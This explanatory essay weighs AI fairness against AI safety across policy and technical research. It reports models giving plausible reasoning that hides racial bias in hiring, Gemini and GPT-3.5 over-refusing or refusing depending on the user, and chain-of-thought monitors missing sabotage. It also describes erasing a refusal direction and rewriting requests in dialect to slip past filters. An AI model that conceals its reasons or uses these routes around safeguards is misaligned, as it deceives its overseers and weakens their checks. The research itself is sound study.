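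Ideological bias is a tendency to favour one political outlook over others. A chatbot that praises one party's tax plans and criticises another's is ideologically biased, even if it treats men and women or Black and White applicants identically. A CV-screening tool can reject women unfairly without expressing a political opinion, so fixing one kind of bias may not fix the other.

Ideological bias is still a proper subject for research. The 2025 safety report defines bias broadly enough to include systems that favour certain worldviews. It found that models lean in different political directions, and it cites some early evidence of an effect on users' opinions. NIST could have added ideological bias to its work on discrimination. Instead, it replaced discrimination with ideological bias, which means it could keep working on "bias" while doing less about discrimination.

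Trump took the new meaning further in July 2025 with an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that put factual accuracy first and do not favour ideological positions. Its main example of such a position is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order's evidence includes an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

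The 2025 safety report discusses similar pictures from Google's Gemini, which showed women of colour as US senators in the 1800s. It suggests that the cause may have been an attempt to make generated images more diverse that did not allow for historical requests. The report and the administration both treat the pictures as errors, but the report sees bias reduction done badly and favours better methods, while the administration sees the attempt to increase diversity as the bias.

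The two meanings overlap in some cases. The order is also against discrimination by race or sex, so a federal agency following it would have reason to reject a model that favoured Black applicants over equally qualified White ones, a fault that an ordinary fairness audit would also find. The two meanings differ on disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump had told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against it. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, as the applicants suing Workday have done, but they have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers themselves.

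In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six working groups. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, so part of the safety work has returned. Another group, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", has the stated tasks of reducing misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Those tasks do not include reducing discrimination between groups of people. The groups on evaluation methods and on AI's risks and impacts might take up discrimination, but NIST does not list it among their aims.

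Outsiders can't measure how much work the consortium lost. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. But the order of events suggests that work on threats didn't displace work on bias. NIST removed fairness and safety from the agreement at the same time, and work on weapons returned more than a year later. Fairness researchers lost support because the government's idea of bias had changed, and they would probably have lost it even if nobody had worried about AI's threats.

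### Delayed rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains separate rules for discrimination and for threats. Its "high-risk" rules cover eight areas in which AI can affect people's rights or safety, including hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. A company that sells CV-screening software, for example, must check its training data for biases, manage risks and allow for human oversight. Other rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including the model helping people make weapons and humans losing control of it.

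In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They postponed most of the high-risk rules but left the main dates for general-purpose models alone:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
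| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 |

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties in the eight areas are unchanged but start 16 months later. Mills (2026) adds in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company that repurposes another firm's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the original provider's duties. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants will therefore be unable to leave compliance entirely to the chatbot's developer once the rules begin.

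The rules on discrimination were delayed while the rules on threats kept their date, but supporters of the delay did not describe it as a trade between the two. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that they spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". From the opposite side, more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions had protested in November 2025 that the wider package of changes, which also affected data protection, would weaken people's digital rights.

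The cost of compliance explains the different treatment better than a preference for work on threats does. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, whereas the high-risk rules affect a great many employers, banks and public offices, so delaying the high-risk rules relieves far more organisations. The delay also frees few resources for work on threats, because different bodies enforce the two sets of rules. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, so a labour inspector who no longer has to check hiring software this year will not test models for bioweapons knowledge instead.

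The delay also affects some protection against threats, because the eight areas include AI that runs critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. The legislators did tighten some rules on present harms. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the same amendments added restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse.

European equality and data protection laws still apply in the meantime. The Dutch data protection authority was able to fine the tax authority without the AI Act. But it acted after the damage was done, and the postponed rules are meant to make companies look for bias before they put a system into use.

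### State laws and proposals in Congress

Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Technology companies and the state's own governor worried about the burden on business. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. As in Europe, the main complaint was about cost, and the delay did not benefit any new programme on catastrophic risk.

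In an executive order of December 2025, Trump objected that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He used the same reasoning in his order on "woke AI". In the December order, he also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its remit extended beyond discrimination laws, so it also threatened state rules on catastrophic risk.

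California regulates both bias and catastrophic risk in AI. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two days later, state regulations took effect that apply employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. The legislature passed the law and a civil rights agency wrote the regulations, so the two efforts hardly competed for the same people's time. A state with one small team for all AI policy might have had to choose between them.

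Congress has passed neither a general law on discrimination by AI nor one on the most capable models. In December 2025, several Democrats reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent checks of systems used in important decisions. A year later, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter *Transformer*, described the main proposals on advanced models: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Growing interest in such bills could eventually mean fewer hearings on discrimination, but nobody has shown that a discrimination bill failed for that reason.

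Congress could also trade protections against bias for safety rules more directly. AI companies would like one national law instead of fifty state laws, and Congress could offer them this in return for accepting a regulator for the most powerful models. If the bargain cancelled every state law on AI, it would remove state protections against biased hiring software. Congress has already considered cancelling state AI laws without offering much in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, after safety advocates and civil rights groups had both campaigned against the moratorium. None of the three proposals on advanced models would override stronger state laws, so none currently involves this trade.

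## Technical work that serves both aims, and where they conflict

A legislature can trade protections against bias for safety rules, but engineers may not face the same choice. If a method both reduces bias and helps people detect or control dangerous behaviour, the next hour spent on it serves both aims, and premise 4 is false for that hour. But a safety measure can also introduce bias, and correcting for bias can make a model less accurate.

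### When instructions to be fair stop working

The best example of work that serves both aims is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which tests whether telling a language model to ignore race and gender makes it do so. Karvonen and Marks took 111 CVs from the information technology industry, varied the name and pronouns on each, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four warnings against discrimination.

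In simple tests the warnings worked. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in four models that anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

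The gap remained after the researchers deleted passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those passages don't explain it on their own. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer therefore can't assume that a warning that worked with one prompt will work with the next.

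The models' written reasoning never revealed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases. One CV described a long technical career in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model noted the CV's poor format but recommended an interview because of the candidate's experience. When the name was Todd Baker, it noted the same experience but rejected him, partly because of the format. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

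### Finding and editing a direction

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads a CV, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps known as layers. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

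Points for texts about Black applicants tend to lie in a slightly different place from points for texts about White applicants. A line from the average of one group to the average of the other gives a direction, and a point's position along it indicates which group the text resembles. Karvonen and Marks used these directions in four steps, repeated at every layer:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and averaged its activations for each group.
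2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much it usually varies, so that a few erratic numbers would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of one. Call this direction u.
3. They found the two groups' average positions along u, and the midpoint between them, b.
4. When the model read a real CV, they moved every activation to the midpoint along u and left everything else about it alone.

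If v is the original activation and v·u its position along the direction, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the direction were (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' average positions along it were 7 and 3. The midpoint is 5. An activation of (5, 5) has position 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is typical of the first group. It is 2 above the midpoint, so we subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and get (3.8, 3.4), whose position is 5. An activation from the second group would also move to position 5. Position along this direction then no longer distinguishes the groups, but the activations keep whatever they encode in other directions, such as years of experience.

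This technique is called affine concept editing. A simpler method sets the position to zero, but zero may be far from the model's usual values. When Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler method on the Gemma-3 models, it damaged them so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names, which instead listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The unedited models favoured the graduates of Black colleges. The edit removed most of this gap, even though the directions it changed came from scenarios that stated or signalled race in other ways.

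The drawbacks varied between models. The table shows each model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of CVs it accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
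| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. That is doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a ten-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one increases the average by only five points, so the edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone.

The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to a model's activations, which the developer has but an employer renting a commercial model does not. *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* acknowledges that it did not compare editing with further training, which might work as well.

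### What a biased CV screener teaches safety researchers

Karvonen and Marks's research on bias drew on money and techniques from AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which also funds technical safety research, helped pay for Karvonen's work, and Marks works at Anthropic. They used a method that safety researchers had developed partly to make models more honest.

Safety researchers get a useful test in return. Many of them hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. To test this method, they need cases where they already know what influenced the answer. Earlier studies planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and found that models often used the hint without mentioning it. Karvonen says that models typically mentioned it 20% to 40% of the time. In the hiring tests, he and Marks examined over 1,000 responses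 and found none that disclosed what had influenced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes the same weakness on questions unrelated to race or gender. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time.

A hiring test takes few resources to run, and swapping the applicant's name shows how much race affected the decision. Researchers could use such tests to try out new methods of detecting hidden influences. If a method can't detect that a model favours an applicant named Tamika over one named Todd, they have little reason to trust it to detect sabotage.

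But the hiring results are not evidence of deliberate deception. To deceive a recruiter, a model would have to represent race as its real reason and conceal it. Karvonen says it is unclear whether the models "know" they are biased. A yes-or-no decision about a CV needs no written reasoning, so the model may decide first and then write a justification that played no part in the decision. A model might be unable to plan a complicated escape from a data centre without writing out the steps, which a monitor could read. But sabotaging an experiment by choosing poor settings may take no more reasoning than rejecting a CV.

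One reader of Karvonen's post argued that companies may not have tried hard to remove this particular bias, because they have good reason to fear headlines about models that reject Black applicants but less reason to fear headlines about models that favor them. If so, this was not a case of a hidden bias remaining after training meant to remove it. Others replied that discrimination in either direction is illegal in many countries where employers use these models, so companies do have a reason to fix it.

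Editing may also be harder to apply to threats. Researchers can easily collect texts about Black and White applicants and compare a model's average activations on them, but nobody has a comparable collection of texts in which a model is known to be plotting against its developer. Similar methods can also remove safeguards. Arditi and colleagues (2024) stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests by erasing a single direction in their activations. Anyone who downloads an open model can use that method, so better tools for editing activations help people who want to misuse models as well as those who want to make them fair.

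### An early case for fairness work as safety work

In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, rated ten fields of research by how much they help prevent existential catastrophes. He gave fairness 6 out of 10, below the 8 he gave both accountability and interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers). Some fields that many safety researchers consider central scored much lower than fairness, including preference learning, which trains AI systems to do what people want and got 1.

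Critch thought that work on fairness makes computer scientists consider society as a whole and the setting in which people will use their inventions. He also hoped it would make them more alert to unfair uses of power, which he argued include putting all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. But he valued the work mainly because he thought it would help governments regulate AI. Companies can resist a rule by saying that nobody knows how to comply with it. Researchers who develop a way to measure and reduce bias weaken that excuse and help to establish that governments can regulate AI at all, which could make it easier to introduce rules against catastrophic risks.

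Critch marked preference learning down because companies would pay for it anyway, and because progress would let them release powerful systems sooner. Other safety researchers objected that a developer who can control what a system tries to do is less likely to build one that tries to do something terrible. Critch called his scores entirely subjective. Someone who disagrees with him about preference learning would probably also rank fairness lower than he did.

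Some of his forecasts look accurate. Preference learning helped turn language models into products that more than a billion people use. Support for the regulatory argument is mixed. The European Union regulated discrimination and large-scale dangers in one law, but then delayed parts of it, mainly the rules on discrimination. Rules on catastrophic risk no longer seem to depend on fairness rules coming first. There is also little sign that fairness research has led many computer scientists to think about existential risk, since most papers in each field don't discuss the other's concerns.

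Critch also expected fairness to become less neglected, with its neglect score falling from 3 in 2020 to 2 by 2030. Since then, the American and British governments have both reduced their support for it, so he might have to raise that score today. He might also find it harder to separate fairness from interpretability, because editing a model to remove racial bias is research in both fields.

### Filters that misjudge dialects

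The best-documented conflict between the two aims concerns filters that block harmful text, which learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2019) found that widely used collections of labelled tweets linked features of African American English with offensiveness. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. The people labelling the tweets were partly responsible, since they marked fewer as offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

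Words for groups can cause the same mistake. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a filter may treat the word as a sign of abuse and block a message from someone describing himself.

Xu and colleagues (2021) found that bias in toxicity filters can carry over to language models. Several methods of making a model's output less toxic also made the model worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. A method that treats dialect as a sign of toxicity steers the model away from dialect as well as toxic text.

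Offensive tweets are not threats in the sense used here, but developers use similar filters to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and those filters can develop the same fault.

Both studies are old for this field. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators, including OpenAI's current moderation tool. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 requests in five dialects of English without changing their meaning. About half the requests were harmless and half harmful. The table compares OpenAI's tool with NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022.

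| Dialect | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless requests flagged by OpenAI's tool | Harmful requests flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

The older filter still makes the mistake that Sap and colleagues described. In one example, it gave a request for a picture of a boy on a skateboard a toxicity score of 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. To test whether unfamiliar spelling was the cause, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard English requests, and the share of harmless requests it flagged barely changed.

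OpenAI's tool hardly ever flagged a harmless request in any dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in most dialects. Its detection rate for harmful requests was 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in standard German. This gap is a failure of both fairness and safety, because people who speak the dialect get less protection from harmful content, and anyone who wants to get past the filter can rewrite a request in dialect.

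No native speakers checked the rewritten requests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that machine-made dialect tends to understate the effects of real speech, so the true gaps may be larger.

### Whether better training removes the conflict

Kim and colleagues then retrained a filter with the same design as NSFW-T. When they used only standard English, its false alarm rate in other dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties made the filter both fairer and more accurate, eliminating the difference and raising average accuracy from 95% to almost 100%. Even a training set with 1% dialect text reduced the difference to about a tenth of a point.

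However, the harmless requests came from captions of ordinary photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so a filter could score almost perfectly by learning to tell the two sources apart. Real users' requests are much harder to classify, and the balance between missed dangers and false alarms may still differ by dialect.

Two other safeguards in the same study show why it is important to measure both aims. PromptGuard extends each request with text optimised for safety, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms. By a rough measure based on how far a picture departs from the request, PromptGuard spoiled about 20% of harmless pictures for users of standard English and 40% to 50% for users of the other dialects, while Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled less than 1% in every dialect. But Safe Latent Diffusion treated dialects alike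 partly because it blocked so little. It let through more than three quarters of the pictures that an automatic classifier had rated toxic, while PromptGuard let through fewer than one in ten.

Filters also operate at several stages, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. Developers filter text before training a model on it, then use reward models to score the model's answers during training. These scores determine which kinds of answer it learns to give. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that these text filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English and that reward models often score it lower. A model trained this way may handle the dialect badly even if the filter that checks users' requests is fair.

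Filters also differ in what they flag, so an audit of one reveals little about another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters used on training text. Three current tools for checking a model's inputs and outputs each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. About two thirds of the flags from Llama-Guard, one of these tools, concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of those from MD-Judge, another, concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

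Activation editing is another way to reduce dialect bias. In one example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, five of the six models tested preferred to continue a conversation in standard English even though it was already in African American English. The researchers reduced this preference by steering the models' activations, a method closely related to the one Karvonen and Marks used on CVs.

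Removing safeguards altogether would not necessarily make a model fairer either. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards had been removed. Without safeguards, the model's explanations to users of African American English scored 11% higher on a measure of readability, which suggests that it simplified its answers for them even more. But this widens the gap between African American English and standard English only if its answers in standard English did not become simpler too.

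### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can depend on what the model infers about the user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users before making the same requests. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. It was also more likely to refuse to argue for a political position that the user would probably disagree with. Refusal rates also varied with the user's favourite American football team, apparently because the model inferred political views from it.

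GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so we can't infer from these results how often current models do the same. But the mechanism could recur in any model that adapts its answers to the user, and companies now advertise this adaptation.

The simplest remedy is to keep the user's identity from affecting whether the model refuses a request. A developer could test this by changing the user's biography and checking that the result stays the same. The remedy would be a clear improvement for ethnicity or the football team a user supports, since neither has any bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

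A model should not ignore some other traits, such as age and profession. It should be more careful about describing drug doses to a 13-year-old than to a nurse. If it ignored these traits, it would have to either refuse the nurse or answer the child. If it relied on what users said about themselves, they could lie. To prevent this, a company would have to check users' documents, which would burden people who lack papers or have reason to protect their privacy. Better design can remove unfair differences between ethnic groups, but for age and profession it moves the conflict from what the model refuses to how the company verifies its users.

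### Google's pictures of the past

In February 2024, some of the pictures Google's Gemini generated of German soldiers in 1943 showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It restored the feature that August, at first only for paying users.

Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, and earlier ones tended to draw doctors and company directors as white men. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president responsible, confirmed that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

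This episode, which people often cite as proof that fairness and safety conflict, involved two faults. The first was a conflict between diversity and historical accuracy and had little to do with threats. Only the second resembles the problem of safety filters blocking innocent requests.

Better design can remove most of the conflict over history. A request for "a doctor" leaves race and gender open, so the model can vary them, but the date in a request for a senator in the 1800s narrows the possibilities. A developer can train a model to recognise the difference and test it on a list of historical requests before release.

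The choice is harder when a request doesn't specify race or gender. Pictures of company directors could match the proportions among directors today, match those in the whole population, or show an equal split. The first option is the most accurate, but it repeats the effects of past discrimination. As with the criteria for fair risk scores, a developer can't satisfy all of these aims at once, and making the model more capable won't determine which one is right.

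### Fixing several faults at once

Some recent work treats bias as one of many faults that developers can correct with the same tools. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including social bias, deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

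Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, and tried it for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before their next attempt. They continued for up to 48 hours.

The tests for social bias measured whether a model described men as more forceful than women in reference letters and biographies, and whether it relied on racial stereotypes. The agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, which used stories about two people in different occupations. It beat the untrained model on unseen tests for the other nine faults too. The social bias tests concern what a model writes about people, so they don't establish that it would choose fairly between job applicants.

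Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, so a full run with five agents would cost at most $960. A laboratory that has already built the system for deception could add bias for little money, so premise 4 is weak here. But people still had to choose the tests and check by hand that each one measured what it was supposed to. Skilled researchers' time is scarcer than computing at this price, and checking tests of bias leaves them less time to check tests of deception.

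Correcting one fault can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a request change. This could help prevent bias, such as a hiring decision that depends on the applicant's name, but it can also reinforce bad tendencies that the model already has. For example, a model could treat all users equally and still be dangerous because it helps any of them commit fraud.

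The remedy is to measure all the faults together. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours, the best method scored 65% on their measure of good behaviour, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

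This approach depends on good tests, and fairness researchers have been building tests for bias for years. One of these tests uses material from the hiring experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. Some threats are much harder to test for. A fault that appears only after an AI agent has worked for several days can't be measured in a half-hour test, and a fault that nobody has noticed yet has no test. Work on those faults will need its own money and staff, and adding bias to a laboratory's checks will do little to help.
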